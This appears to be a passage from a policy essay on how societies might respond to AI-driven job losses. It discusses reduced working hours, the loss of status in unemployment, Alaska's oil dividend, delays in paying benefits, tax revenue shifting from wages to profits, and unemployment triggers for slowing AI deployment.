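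Shorter hours could preserve both income and employment if AI did only part of each job. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work at a firm with 100 accountants. The firm could dismiss 20 of them, or keep everyone and cut the week from 40 hours to 32. If it kept weekly pay the same, the staff would receive the whole saving as free time, and the firm would have no financial reason to buy the system unless it also improved the work. Splitting the saving would give both sides a reason to agree. But if AI took over 90% of the work, the same method would leave a four-hour week, and few employers would pay a full salary for four hours.

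Status is harder to replace. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann's *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) found that unemployment reduced German men's satisfaction with life by much more than the loss of income could explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb later found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became happier when they officially retired, although their daily lives changed little. Much of the damage may therefore come from failing to do what others expect. If many people stopped working and nobody looked down on them, the damage might be smaller, but social expectations can take decades to change.

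Amodei thinks that meaning and agency will ultimately matter more than income, and that policy can do little about them except gain time by slowing job losses and supporting people. This is a reason to slow deployment somewhat even if compensation is generous. The reason is stronger for people late in their careers, such as a 58-year-old who could work until retirement, than for students who will never enter the career at all.

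Workers' bargaining power depends on other people needing their work. The longshoremen got their guarantees because employers needed their agreement to introduce machines. A displaced accountant with a generous benefit has enough money but no work to withhold. The "worker voice" that OpenAI recommends would give employees formal input into how their employer uses AI, but no right to refuse it. Workers who want lasting ownership or guaranteed payments will probably have to negotiate while employers still need them, and a slowdown would give them more time to do so.

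Political voice raises a similar problem, because a legislature that creates a payment can also reduce it. For more than 30 years Alaska, whose oil fund resembles OpenAI's proposal, used a formula to set the annual dividend it paid residents. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and politicians have decided the amount each year since. Alaskans can still vote for candidates who promise larger dividends, but they would be in a weaker position if their government no longer needed their work or taxes.

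### Whether support would be ready in time

Direct support works only if it reaches people before they run out of money. Anthropic notes that many US states still pay unemployment benefits through old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Worldwide, only 52% of people have any form of social protection. The automatic triggers OpenAI proposes would remove the wait for a vote, but states whose computers couldn't process the claims would still pay late.

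Paying for the support could also become harder if AI shifts income from wages to profits, because governments tax wages more heavily. Suppose wages are 60% of an economy and taxed at 30%, while profits are 40% and taxed at 15%. The government collects 24% of the total. If the wage share falls to 40%, it collects 21%, and the economy has to grow by 14% just to restore the lost revenue, before funding any new benefits. AI might easily produce that much growth, but the layoffs could come first. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe the nature, size and timing of AI's economic effects as highly uncertain, so a government cannot count on the growth coming when it needs the money.

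Waiting for a national crisis before slowing AI could also leave too little time. If unemployment rose from 4.3% by half a point a month, it would pass 10% in just under a year. If Congress then needed another year to pass and enforce a rule, unemployment would reach about 16% before the rule had any effect. Congress could avoid most of this delay by writing the rule now and having it take effect only if a trigger was met.

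The unemployment rate might never reach the trigger even if some occupations were in serious trouble. In the middle of three scenarios Anthropic published in September, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, but national unemployment reaches only 4.6%. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model ignores the spending that displaced workers would cut, so unemployment could be higher. Anthropic recommends watching pay, underemployment and other measures as well. The time displaced workers take to find new jobs would be a better trigger.
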